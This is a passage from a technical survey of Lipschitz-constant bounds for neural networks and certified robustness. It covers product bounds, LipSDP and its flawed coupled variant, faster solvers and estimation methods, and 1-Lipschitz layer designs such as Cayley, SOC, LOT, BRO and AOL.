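| 1, no activation | 2√N | √N | 2 |
| 1/N, no activation | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2/N, followed by ReLU | 2.83 | 1 | 2.83 |

If the weights have unit variance, doubling the width multiplies each layer's norm by √2 and the product bound of ten layers by 32. If they have variance 1/N, it changes neither. The typical gain follows the same pattern, so the ratio in the last column does not depend on N. In any ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive factor multiplies the product bound and the true Lipschitz constant by the same amount, so the bound stays equally loose. If a paper reports only how a bound grows with width, that growth may therefore reflect the choice of starting weights.

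The √d in the theorems also depends partly on the initialisation convention. The theorems set the variance of a layer's weights from its number of outputs, but in practice He initialisation usually uses the number of inputs. Geuchen and colleagues point out that this multiplies all their bounds by 1/√d. The Euclidean constant of a wide random network then no longer grows with the input dimension.

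Zhou and Schoellig's lower bound is the norm of the product of the weight matrices, which is the Lipschitz constant of the network with its activations removed. This bound is valid for a tanh network without biases, because the network's derivative at zero equals that product. It can fail for ReLU networks. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the product of its two weight matrices is 2. Their formula for how the lower bound grows is a conjecture, which they support with simulations.

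They also applied the analysis to a control system with a random network in the loop, comparing architectures that all have 300 hidden units. For each architecture, they drew 50 networks with unit-variance weights. The system was stable in every case with one layer of 300 units, but in only 32% of cases with 30 layers of 10 units. They suggest choosing the architecture with care or regularising the weights. The result depends heavily on how the weights are scaled, since a layer of width 10 with unit-variance weights makes a typical signal about 3.2 times as long before the activation, and 30 such layers compound this growth. Depth would have had a much weaker effect if the variance had been adjusted to the width.

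### Measurements on trained networks

These calculations leave out the effects of training on the weights. The layers adapt to the same data, so the directions that one layer stretches may come to match those that the next layer stretches. The true Lipschitz constant of a large trained network is impractical to compute, but it can be bounded from above and below. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, use the product bound as the upper bound. For the lower bound, they take the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over all training examples, or over a large sample of them. The ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound is the most by which the product bound can exceed the true constant, because the network may be steeper at inputs they did not check.

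They checked the lower end on a problem small enough to search thoroughly. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units learned to separate three classes of points in the plane from 45 examples. The steepest slope at a training example was 135.8. A search over a million points covering the region found a maximum of 144.2, and widening the search area did not raise it. The product bound was 389.1, about 2.7 times that maximum. The steepest slopes lay near the boundaries between classes, and the training examples were close enough to those boundaries for their steepest slope to be within 6% of the maximum.

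For ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, trained on the ImageNet photographs, the product bound exceeded the steepest slope found on 200,000 training images by about 40 orders of magnitude. Before training, the bound was already on the order of 10²⁷. Modest factors at each layer can produce a gap this large. ResNet-50 has 16 residual blocks with three convolutions each, so a gap of 10⁴⁰ requires an average factor of only about 316 per block, or 7 per convolution. For one transformer trained under a Lipschitz bound, the proven bound reached 10²⁶⁴.

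The gap also widened during training. From epoch 60 on (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the product bound grew roughly as the number of epochs to the power 7.3, and the steepest slope grew roughly as the square root of the number of epochs. By these fits, the bound grew 19-fold and the slope 1.2-fold between epochs 60 and 90.

A search limited to training images could miss inputs where the network's slope is much steeper. Khromov and Singh tested this on ResNet-18, a shallower relative of ResNet-50, by averaging pairs of the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes. The slopes at the averaged images were higher, but by less than a factor of 2. On small CIFAR-10 networks, adversarial perturbations raised the largest slope by less than 5% and sometimes lowered it. Both checks stay fairly close to the data, and the adversarial attack maximises the loss rather than the slope. The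 results make it plausible that most of the gap of 40 orders of magnitude comes from looseness in the bound, but they cannot prove it for inputs that look nothing like photographs.

The effect of depth is easier to isolate in small networks. Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 units on MNIST1D, a simplified set of digit-like signals with 40 values each. They fitted power laws to the results for networks with two or more layers. The fits imply the following changes as depth increases from two to five layers.

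| From 2 to 5 hidden layers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | × 1.3 | × 21 |
| Steepest slope on the training data | × 0.10 | × 6.4 |
| Ratio of the two | × 13 | × 3.3 |

Deeper networks were flatter before training but steeper after it. The initial flatness suggests that their starting weights were too small to preserve lengths through ReLU. The ratio grew with depth in both cases, but much less after training, as one would expect if training partly aligns the layers. Four depths are too few to tell a power law from exponential growth, so the fits are little help in predicting the ratio for networks with 50 layers.

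Width had a less uniform effect. As networks grow, their test loss often falls, rises to a peak where the number of parameters roughly equals the number of training examples, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent, and Khromov and Singh found that the steepest slope and the product bound follow it too. They trained five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, measuring width as the number of channels in the first layer. The peak should come at a width of 11 or 12. The steepest slopes from one training run at each of six widths were as follows:

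| Width | Steepest slope on the training data |
|---|---|
| 5 | 148 |
| 7 | 634 |
| 10 | 756 |
| 20 | 172 |
| 30 | 124 |
| 40 | 106 |

Past the peak, wider networks were flatter even though their training did not penalise steepness. This agrees with Bubeck and Sellke's theorem that a model that fits its training data exactly can have a small Lipschitz constant only if it has many more parameters than data points.

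The product bound does not always improve with width. In fully connected networks on MNIST1D, it seemed to rise again at the largest widths. Training can also narrow the gap in a very wide network. With one hidden layer of 256 units, the product bound grew 66-fold during training and the steepest slope 63-fold, so their ratio hardly changed. With 65,536 units, the product bound grew 10-fold and the slope 40-fold, which cut the ratio to about a quarter of its initial value. One plausible reason is that a very wide random network starts with a large mismatch between its layers, of the order of √(N/d), which training reduces.

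In another experiment, Khromov and Singh added a penalty on the steepest slope to the training objective. The test loss improved, but the product bound barely changed. A low slope at the data therefore does not guarantee a useful certificate from the product bound. Ordinary training does not penalize a large bound.

### Input dimension and the change from ℓ2 to ℓ∞

A Lipschitz certificate with ℓ2 radius r also guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d, where d is the input dimension. This is because a perturbation whose entries are all at most t in size has Euclidean length at most √d·t, with equality when every entry has size t.

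On CIFAR-10, this conversion turns the usual ℓ2 radius of 36/255 into 0.65/255 per colour value. For colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388, so the same radius covers 0.09/255 per value, less than a tenth of one brightness step. To guarantee robustness to a change of one full step in every value, the ℓ2 radius would have to be about 0.22 on CIFAR-10 and 1.52 on the larger images.

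The loss from this conversion depends on the network. Suppose the difference between two logits has gradient g near an image. An ℓ2 perturbation of size t can change the difference by about t·‖g‖₂, and an ℓ∞ perturbation of the same size can change it by about t·‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of g. The conversion loses nothing if all entries of g have the same absolute value, because ‖g‖₁ is then exactly √d·‖g‖₂. If the difference depends on a single colour value, the two norms are equal and the converted radius is too small by a factor of √d. A bound computed directly in ℓ∞ could then certify a much larger radius.

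Dirksen and colleagues show that for sufficiently wide random networks without biases, the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is of order d·√(ln(eL)), where d is the input dimension and L is the depth. This is about √d times the ℓ2 constant. Spreading a perturbation over all inputs makes it that much more powerful because the gradient has entries of similar size almost everywhere.

For perturbations measured in ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes, however, the relevant slope at a fixed input is the largest entry of g. This is only of order √(ln d), while the global ℓ1 constant is of order √(d·ln(eL)). The network is therefore far more sensitive to a change in one input coordinate at some points than at a typical point. A global ℓ1 certificate would greatly understate robustness at most inputs, even with the exact constant.

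Comparing results at a fixed ℓ2 radius across image sizes can also mislead, because the same radius covers a smaller visible change in a larger image. If we enlarge a CIFAR-10 image to 224 × 224 by turning each pixel into a 7 × 7 block, every perturbation looks the same but becomes 7 times as long in ℓ2. A radius of 36/255 on the small image therefore corresponds to 252/255 on the large one. Distances between different images grow by the same factor, which leaves room for larger margins at the same Lipschitz constant. The norm of a convolution hardly depends on image size, since a larger grid only samples the kernel's Fourier transform more finely, so higher resolution need not make the product bound worse.

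## Tighter bounds for a network that is already trained

The product bound assumes that each layer receives exactly the change it stretches most. A tighter calculation for a trained network analyses neighbouring layers together and uses the fact that common activation functions never decrease when their input increases. This brings the bound closer to the true Lipschitz constant without changing the weights.

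### One inequality per neuron

The best-known calculation of this kind is LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. It starts from a single neuron. Suppose the neuron's input changes by Δv and its output by Δz. The slope of ReLU or tanh between any two points lies between 0 and 1, so Δz has the same sign as Δv and is no larger. Both facts fit into one inequality:

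Δz · (Δv − Δz) ≥ 0.

The product bound uses only |Δz| ≤ |Δv|. Syed and Hu (2025) point out in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that it therefore has to hold for every 1-Lipschitz activation, including ones with negative slopes.

Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₁φ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁. When x changes by Δx, the inputs of the hidden neurons change by W₀Δx and the output changes by W₁Δz. LipSDP multiplies the inequality of neuron i by a number tᵢ ≥ 0, its multiplier, and adds up the results. With the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix T, twice the sum is

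2Δzᵀ T (W₀Δx − Δz) ≥ 0.

We want a number ρ with ‖W₁Δz‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², because √ρ is then a Lipschitz bound. It is enough that, for all vectors Δx and Δz,

‖W₁Δz‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + 2Δzᵀ T (W₀Δx − Δz) ≤ 0.

The last term is never negative for changes that the network can produce, so the first two terms together cannot be positive. The whole expression is quadratic in Δx and Δz, and the condition is the same as requiring that the block matrix (rows separated by a semicolon)

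[ −ρI , W₀ᵀT ; TW₀ , W₁ᵀW₁ − 2T ]

has no positive eigenvalue. This is a linear matrix inequality, since ρ and the multipliers enter the matrix linearly. Finding the smallest ρ is then a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers handle. A poor choice of multipliers makes the bound looser but never false.

### Two neurons by hand

The function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has a product bound of 2 and a true constant of 1. Here W₀ is the column (1, −1) and W₁ is the row (1, 1). By symmetry, both multipliers can have the same value t. Write d for the change in x, s for Δz₁ + Δz₂ and r for Δz₁ − Δz₂. The expression above becomes

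(1 − t)s² − ρd² + 2tdr − tr².

It stays at or below zero for every s only if t ≥ 1, and for every d and r only if ρ ≥ t. The smallest possible ρ is 1, so LipSDP finds the exact constant.

For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, the output change is r instead of s. The condition becomes ρ ≥ t²/(t − 1), and the right side has its minimum, 4, at t = 2. LipSDP therefore returns √4 = 2, which is no better than the product bound, although the true constant is again 1.

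No choice of multipliers could have given a tighter bound. The LipSDP bound holds for every activation with slopes between 0 and 1, including the identity. A network with the identity as its activation is just the product of its weight matrices, so the LipSDP bound is always at least the norm of that product, which is 2 in the second example.

This floor limits how much LipSDP can improve the bound for deep ReLU networks. For 50 wide random layers with He initialisation, the product bound is 2.83⁵⁰, or about 4 × 10²², and the norm of the product of the matrices is about 4 × 10⁸, so LipSDP can remove at most 14 orders of magnitude from the bound. The true constant of the hidden layers stays below a fixed number at any depth, so the looseness of LipSDP still grows by a factor of at least about 1.41 per layer. The slope condition allows all units to be active at once, although about half are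 inactive at any given input.

In the original experiments, on MNIST classifiers with five hidden layers, Fazlyab and colleagues found that LipSDP gave tighter bounds than two competing methods, and that its bounds were close to the norm of the product of the weight matrices. This closeness shows only that LipSDP had nearly reached its own floor. They concluded that their bounds almost match the true Lipschitz constant because they took the norm to be a lower limit on it, but for a ReLU network the norm can exceed the true constant, as the second example shows.

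### The error in the coupled version

LipSDP came in three variants. LipSDP-Layer has one multiplier per layer, LipSDP-Neuron has one per neuron, and LipSDP-Network adds one for every pair of neurons. LipSDP-Network was meant to be the most accurate, but Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) showed with two small counterexamples in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* that its bound does not always hold.

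The extra multipliers rest on the claim that the differences between two neurons obey the same inequality as a single neuron:

(Δz₁ − Δz₂) · ((Δv₁ − Δv₂) − (Δz₁ − Δz₂)) ≥ 0.

Suppose the input of one ReLU neuron rises from −1.5 to 0 and the input of another rises from 0 to 1. The outputs change by 0 and 1. The left side is then (−1) · (0.5 + 1) = −1.5, so the claim fails. (Pauli and colleagues work with twice this expression and print −2 where the arithmetic gives −3, but only the sign matters.) Fazlyab and colleagues shift each neuron's activation function so that its starting point becomes zero, then apply a lemma about identical functions. The proof fails because neurons that start at different points have different functions after the shift.

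The error can make the bound far too low. Pauli and colleagues built a network from two tanh neurons, f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5, which resembles a cosine near zero and has a steepest slope of about 0.93. Because both neurons have the same input weight, a single pair multiplier makes the off-diagonal blocks of the matrix vanish, and the inequality then holds for any ρ above zero. The coupled method would therefore wrongly certify that the function is almost constant. With separate multipliers, LipSDP gives a correct bound of 1, while the product bound is 2.

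LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer remain valid, but the error spread to later work. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) offered a setting that couples nearby neurons to tighten the bound. According to a footnote added after publication, only the uncoupled setting is guaranteed to give a valid bound.

### What the semidefinite program costs

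With more layers, the matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron. Fazlyab and colleagues timed LipSDP-Neuron on networks with one hidden layer, using a nine-core computer with 16 GB of memory. It took 5 seconds for 500 neurons and 735 seconds for 3,000, so the time grew roughly as the number of neurons to the power 2.8. LipSDP-Layer took 473 seconds for the network with 3,000 neurons.

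For convolutional networks, they suggest writing each convolution as a dense layer. A layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 values then has 65,536 neurons. If the same trend held, a single such layer would take about six weeks.

Their largest network had 50,000 neurons in 500 layers. LipSDP-Neuron finished in 708 seconds, but it did so by cutting the network into 100 pieces of five layers each and multiplying their bounds. Each cut brings back the assumption behind the product bound, so the running time is little evidence of how well LipSDP handles depth.

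### Splitting the inequality without multiplying

The problem can be split in better ways, because the large matrix has nonzero blocks only where two neighbouring layers meet. Xue and colleagues used this pattern to replace the large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones, each covering two adjacent layers. Their method, Chordal-LipSDP, gives exactly the same bound as LipSDP and is much faster beyond about 20 layers. They tested it on random networks with up to 50 layers of up to 50 neurons each. The product bound took less than 0.1 seconds on networks of these sizes.

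*Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) uses control theory to derive a similar decomposition. The method is equivalent to LipSDP for fully connected networks. For convolutions, it avoids the conversion to dense layers but introduces additional sources of looseness. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) extends LipSDP to activations that do not satisfy the slope condition.

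Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, go through the network one layer at a time. They prove that the large inequality holds exactly when a sequence of small ones does, each the size of one layer. The result can still be looser than the LipSDP optimum, because their algorithm fixes each layer's multipliers before reaching most of the later layers. The more accurate version solves a small semidefinite program per layer and takes the next layer into account. A second version, ECLipsE-Fast, needs no solver. Xu and Sivaranjani report speedups of up to several thousand times, with bounds close to or better than those of existing methods. Every ECLipsE solution is also a permitted solution of LipSDP-Neuron, so a better bound is possible only where the other method was simplified or cut into pieces.

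ECLipsE-Fast is simple enough to show how much it can gain. In Syed and Hu's notation it starts with M = I and repeats two steps for each hidden layer with weight matrix W:

1. Set λ = 1/‖WM⁻¹Wᵀ‖, where ‖·‖ is the spectral norm.
2. Replace M by 2λI − λ²WM⁻¹Wᵀ.

The bound is the square root of ‖WM⁻¹Wᵀ‖ for the output layer. After step 2, all eigenvalues of M lie between λ and 2λ. If they all equalled λ at every layer, so that M was λI, the result would be exactly the product bound. ECLipsE-Fast is therefore never looser than the product bound, but each hidden layer can tighten the bound by a factor of at most √2. In a wide random network with He initialisation, the ECLipsE-Fast bound would still at least double with every layer.

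The following table shows the results of applying the methods to small networks. The last network is the pair of matrices diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10), now with a ReLU between them.

| Network | Product bound | ECLipsE-Fast | LipSDP-Neuron | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Two tanh neurons of Pauli and colleagues | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.93 |
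| diag(10, 0.1), ReLU, diag(0.1, 10) | 100 | 70.7 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the two neurons need multipliers of 0.01 and 100, which a method with a single multiplier for the layer cannot provide.

Syed and Hu loosened this restriction, still without using a solver. One of their bounds multiplies λ by a constant c between 0 and 2, which raises the largest possible gain per layer from √2 to 2. Another computes a separate multiplier for each neuron from the row sums of WM⁻¹Wᵀ. It gives the exact value of 1 in the last row of the table, and it runs faster because it replaces a spectral norm with a sum. No formula was best in every case, so they suggest computing all of them and keeping the smallest result.

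The gains on larger networks were modest. On four MNIST networks with three layers of 100 to 400 neurons, the best new bound was 3% to 8% lower than that of ECLipsE-Fast (for instance, 17.32 instead of 18.79). On a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, the best new bound was 9% lower. The widest 100-layer networks tested had 160 neurons per layer. The comparison leaves out the product bound, so these figures do not measure the total gain.

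### Sketching

Random projection, or sketching, may scale further. ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, use it in training, but it is also relevant to bounding a trained network. They first split the problem into one independent condition per layer, τI − WᵀW ⪰ 0 (no negative eigenvalues). They prove that multiplying the resulting bounds gives exactly the product of the spectral norms, so this split loses all the accuracy that LipSDP gained. They then check each condition only on a random m-dimensional subspace, where m is much smaller than the layer's width.

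They state that the bound survives this step with high probability, citing the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. That lemma concerns lengths within a fixed set of vectors, but the spectral norm depends on every direction, and the most stretched one usually lies almost entirely outside a small random subspace. Suppose a layer with 1,000 inputs stretches one direction by 10 and leaves all others unchanged. A random subspace of 10 dimensions contains on average 1% of that direction's squared length. The largest squared stretch within the subspace is then about 1 + 99 · 0.01, or 2, so the check would give a norm of about 1.4 instead of 10. Because the sketched condition is necessary but not sufficient, a certificate would need a separate calculation of the true norms after training.

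Their comparison on ResNet-18 still indicates how much computing power and memory semidefinite methods need at that size. It includes LipDiff, which turns LipSDP into an eigenvalue minimisation problem.

| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | Product-based training | LipDiff | Sketching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported Lipschitz value | 195,633 | 52,546 | 65,464 |
| Accuracy | 35.5% | 66% | 63% |
| Time | 36 minutes | 8.2 hours | 26 minutes |
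| Memory | 5.3 GB | 116.8 GB | 5.4 GB |

The accuracies show that each column describes a differently trained network, so the ratio of the values does not measure how much tighter one calculation is than another. The version of LipDiff with exact eigenvalues could not run at this size.

### Searches over activation patterns

SeqLip, from Scaman and Virmaux's 2018 paper, bounds the Lipschitz constant by considering the possible slopes of the neurons. With one hidden layer, the network's Jacobian is W₁DW₀, where D is a diagonal matrix of slopes between 0 and 1, and SeqLip maximises the norm of W₁DW₀ over all D. For a deeper network, it takes the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ of each weight matrix and assigns one square root of Σ to the activation layer before it and another to the one after. Each activation layer then contributes one factor, a maximum over its slopes, which is large only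 if some choice of slopes aligns the strongest output directions of one weight matrix with the strongest input directions of the next. The product of these factors is a proven upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

Each maximum again occurs where every slope is 0 or 1, but only small layers have few enough combinations to try them all. Scaman and Virmaux therefore used a greedy search for larger networks. This search can stop below the maximum, and Fazlyab and colleagues warn that its result may underestimate the Lipschitz constant. The greedy version is the only one practical for image classifiers, but it gives an estimate that cannot support a certificate.

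LiPopt (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) uses polynomial optimisation. An output's rate of change in a given direction is a polynomial in the neurons' slopes and the direction's coordinates. The maximum of this polynomial over the permitted values is a Lipschitz bound. A sequence of convex relaxations approaches that maximum from above, so each relaxation also gives a proven bound. LiPopt also works directly in ℓ∞, which avoids the factor of √d that can be lost when converting an ℓ2 bound. In ℓ2, according to Xue and colleagues, LipSDP has given tighter bounds than LiPopt in experiments.

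All these methods allow combinations of slopes that no input produces. Jordan and Dimakis's LipMIP (2020) excludes such combinations with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets a variable that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not, and linear constraints tie it to the inputs that cause that state. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), these constraints prevent both neurons from being active at once, so the result is the correct value of 1. LipMIP computes the exact constant in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. Exact computation is NP-hard, so the time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons whose state is undecided. If the solver is stopped early, it still gives a valid upper bound, because it maintains one throughout the run.

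CLEVER (2018), by Weng and colleagues, measures gradients at random points near an input and uses extreme value theory to estimate the largest gradient in the neighbourhood. The method scales to large networks, but Fazlyab and colleagues note that the result is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. If the function is steep in only a billionth of the neighbourhood's volume, a million random points will miss that region 99.9% of the time. When they do, the sample contains no evidence of the region, but an attacker who follows the gradient may still find it.

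### Local bounds from neurons that cannot switch

Restricting the calculation to a ball around one input removes many impossible combinations with little extra computation. For example, in ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), only the first neuron is active for inputs between 0.5 and 1.5. Deleting the second leaves two layers that each have norm 1, so even the product bound gives the exact local constant.

A short calculation finds the fixed neurons in a first layer. If the input moves by at most r in ℓ2, the value entering a neuron with weight vector w changes by at most r‖w‖₂. If this whole range of values is negative, the neuron's slope is zero everywhere in the ball, and we can delete its row in one weight matrix and its column in the next. If the whole range is positive, the slope is exactly 1. The slope is undetermined only for neurons whose range includes zero.

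In later layers, the ranges are computed from those of the previous layer. Interval arithmetic assumes that each neuron can take its worst value independently of the others, so the ranges widen quickly. With 100 inputs and weights of ±0.1, the ranges become ten times wider at each layer, even though each neuron's weight vector has length 1. Linear bounds instead enclose each neuron between two linear functions of the original input. Opposite effects of the same input can then cancel, so this method gives narrower ranges and fixes more neurons, but it takes longer to compute.

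Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, delete inactive neurons before taking the norms of the layers. Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, apply linear bounds to the Jacobian itself. Both bounds are proven, but the calculation must be repeated for every image. The size of the ball is a compromise, as with Hein and Andriushchenko's local bound, but here the reason is that a larger ball leaves more neurons that could be either active or inactive.

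LipSDP can use the same information. If a neuron's slope lies between α and β throughout the ball, the inequality for that neuron becomes (Δz − αΔv) · (βΔv − Δz) ≥ 0. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* gives every neuron its own α and β and still processes the network piece by piece. Using local slope ranges also helps with tanh neurons, which never switch off completely but may have a narrow range of slopes near a given input. The ranges narrow as the ball shrinks, which is why the method's bounds on small regions came so close to the gradient norm at the centre.

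### What an exact constant would still leave

Fazlyab and colleagues write that a more accurate Lipschitz bound directly increases the perturbation that can be certified. This holds until the bound equals the true constant. But Brau and colleagues stress that ordinary training does not push the decision boundary away from the data, so a better estimate does not by itself produce large certificates.

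How much a tighter bound can help depends on the network. For Tsuzuku and colleagues' small MNIST network, the exact constant would have given useful radii. It would help less for Khromov and Singh's small CIFAR-10 networks. Even the flattest of these had a slope of 106 somewhere on the training data, so with a margin of 10 its certified radius could be at most 0.067, under half the usual 36/255, even with the exact constant. A local constant could certify a larger radius for some images, but never beyond the nearest change of class, which can be just as close, as it was for the ordinary ResNet-56.

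Changing a network's weights can lower its Lipschitz bound more than refining how the bound is calculated. For an ordinarily trained MNIST network with 96.5% accuracy, ul Abdeen and colleagues report a bound of 140.6. When they included the semidefinite constraint in training, the bound fell to 9.8 and accuracy was 97.1%.

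## Layers built so that their constant is at most one

Calculating a tighter bound does not lower a network's true Lipschitz constant, so many certified classifiers are built from 1-Lipschitz layers, which never increase the distance between two inputs. Their product bound is 1 whatever parameter values training produces, and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. The bound can still be loose, because the network's true Lipschitz constant may be far below 1, in which case the margins are also small.

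### Why dividing by the spectral norm is not enough

The simplest 1-Lipschitz layer divides its weight matrix by the spectral norm. Miyato and colleagues introduced this method, spectral normalisation, in 2018 for training generative networks. It sets the largest singular value to 1 but scales down all the others by the same factor.

A wide Gaussian matrix whose entries have variance 1/N has norm 2, so dividing it by its norm lowers its typical gain from 1 to 1/2. After ten such layers without activations, a typical signal has about a thousandth of its original length. The input that shrinks least keeps 5.34/1,024 of its length, or about 0.5%. The proven bound is 1 and the true constant is 0.0052, so the bound is 192 times too high, the same factor as before the division.

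Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, describe how normalising the weight matrices can shrink activations in the forward pass and gradients in the backward pass, so the network may fail to fit its data. Normalising during training works better than normalising afterwards because the optimiser can then search for matrices that lose less of the signal.

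Orthogonal layers avoid the loss. If QᵀQ = I, then ‖Qx‖² = xᵀQᵀQx = ‖x‖² for every x. A product of such matrices also preserves length, so the bound of 1 is exact for the linear part of the network at any depth. It remains exact with an activation that also preserves length, such as MaxMin, which sorts the units in pairs.

A layer that reduces the width cannot be square, but it can have orthonormal rows, which give it norm 1 but send some directions to zero. If the widths never increase from one layer to the next, the product of these matrices also has orthonormal rows, and the bound is still exact. After a widening layer, the bound can be loose. For example, if one layer maps x to (x, 0) and the next keeps only the second entry, the output is always zero, although both layers have norm 1.

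Brau and colleagues sort existing methods by whether they impose the constraint in the loss, the parameters or the optimiser.

### A penalty in the loss

Parseval networks (2017) add a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix W:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖_F².

It is zero exactly when the columns of W are orthonormal. As Brau and colleagues show, gradient descent on this penalty alone, with the right step size, is the same as a classical algorithm, the Björck–Bowie iteration

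W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

The iteration keeps the singular vectors and replaces each singular value σ by σ(3 − σ²)/2. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and then 0.999 over four steps. Near 1, each step roughly squares the remaining error, but a very small value grows by a factor of only 1.5 per step.

During training, each update to reduce the classification loss moves the weights away from orthogonality, and there is time for only a few orthogonalization iterations afterward. The matrices end up close to orthogonal, but their norms are not guaranteed to be at most 1. An excess of 1% per layer would raise the bound of a 50-layer network from 1 to 1.64. The network can still have a valid certificate if the bound is calculated from the layers' actual norms after training.

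### Maps from free parameters to orthogonal matrices

Most methods build the constraint into the layer's parameterization. The layer learns an unconstrained matrix θ and multiplies its input by Φ(θ), where Φ maps any θ to a matrix of norm at most 1, so ordinary gradient descent can run on θ. During training, every forward pass evaluates Φ and every backward pass differentiates through it. After training, most methods can compute Φ(θ) once and store it.

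| Layer | Matrix Φ(θ) for a dense layer | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| BCOP | Limit of the Björck–Bowie iteration from θ | Repeated matrix products |
| SOC | exp(θ − θᵀ) | Truncated power series |
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, with A = θ − θᵀ | Matrix inverse |
| LOT | θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) | Newton iteration |
| BRO | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | Inverse of a smaller matrix |
| AOL | θD, with D a diagonal rescaling | Sums of absolute values |

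The Cayley transform has a short proof. The matrix A = θ − θᵀ is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. The number yᵀAy therefore equals its own negative, so it is zero for every y. This removes the cross terms from two squared lengths:

‖(I − A)y‖² = ‖y‖² + ‖Ay‖² = ‖(I + A)y‖².

The right-hand side is positive for every nonzero y, so I + A has an inverse. With y = (I + A)⁻¹x, the left side becomes the squared length of the layer's output and the right side becomes ‖x‖², so the layer preserves the length of every input.

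The transform can't produce an orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1. In two dimensions, for example, a skew-symmetric matrix with entries ±a gives a rotation by 2·arctan(a), so a half-turn would require an infinite a. The half-turn has determinant 1, so the transform doesn't reach every orthogonal matrix with determinant 1, although *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) describes it as a one-to-one map onto all of them. The same paper gives a version for rectangular matrices.

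SOC (skew orthogonal convolution) uses the exponential exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, again with a skew-symmetric A. The transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal. In practice, the layer has to truncate this series. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual settings as five terms in training and twelve at inference, with A scaled to norm 1. The missing terms then have a total norm of at most 0.01 in training and less than 10⁻⁸ at inference. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier warnings that truncation can push a layer's constant above 1. With these settings, this is mainly a concern for the five-term version.

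LOT (layer-wise orthogonal training) computes the polar factor of θ. If θ has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, this factor is θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) = UVᵀ, whose singular values are all 1. LOT approximates the inverse square root with ten steps of a Newton iteration, which changes the singular values by the same rule as the Björck–Bowie iteration. Ten steps can therefore enlarge a small singular value at most 58-fold. In a square Gaussian matrix of width 500, the smallest singular value is typically about a thousandth of the largest, so ten steps leave it near 0.06. LOT normally starts from the identity. Lai and colleagues found that He initialisation produced a layer that was not orthogonal, and the limited growth of small singular values probably explains part of this. They also found the iteration numerically unstable for ill-conditioned parameters, even in 64-bit arithmetic.

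The block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer needs no iteration. Its parameter θ is a tall m × n matrix, and P = θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ projects onto the span of its columns. The layer's matrix I − 2P reverses the component of the input in that space and leaves the rest unchanged. Because P² = P, the square (I − 2P)² equals I − 4P + 4P = I. The matrix is also symmetric, so it is orthogonal. The only matrix to invert is θᵀθ, which is n × n.

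A single BRO layer can only represent a reflection, with n eigenvalues equal to −1 and m − n equal to 1, so it cannot represent a quarter-turn. Two reflections can combine to form a rotation, so a stack of layers is less limited than one. If θ is square and invertible, the layer computes −x whatever the values in θ, so training cannot change its output. Lai and colleagues therefore choose n below m.

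### AOL and its proof

AOL, the almost-orthogonal Lipschitz layer of Prach and Lampert, takes an arbitrary matrix P and rescales its columns. With M = PᵀP, the matrix of inner products between the columns, column i gets the factor

Dᵢᵢ = (Σⱼ |Mᵢⱼ|)^(−1/2).

(If the sum is zero, the column is zero and so is the factor.) To see that PD has norm at most 1, take any vector v and write w = Dv. Then

‖PDv‖² = Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ ≤ Σᵢⱼ |Mᵢⱼ| · ½(wᵢ² + wⱼ²) = Σᵢ (Σⱼ |Mᵢⱼ|) wᵢ² ≤ ‖v‖².

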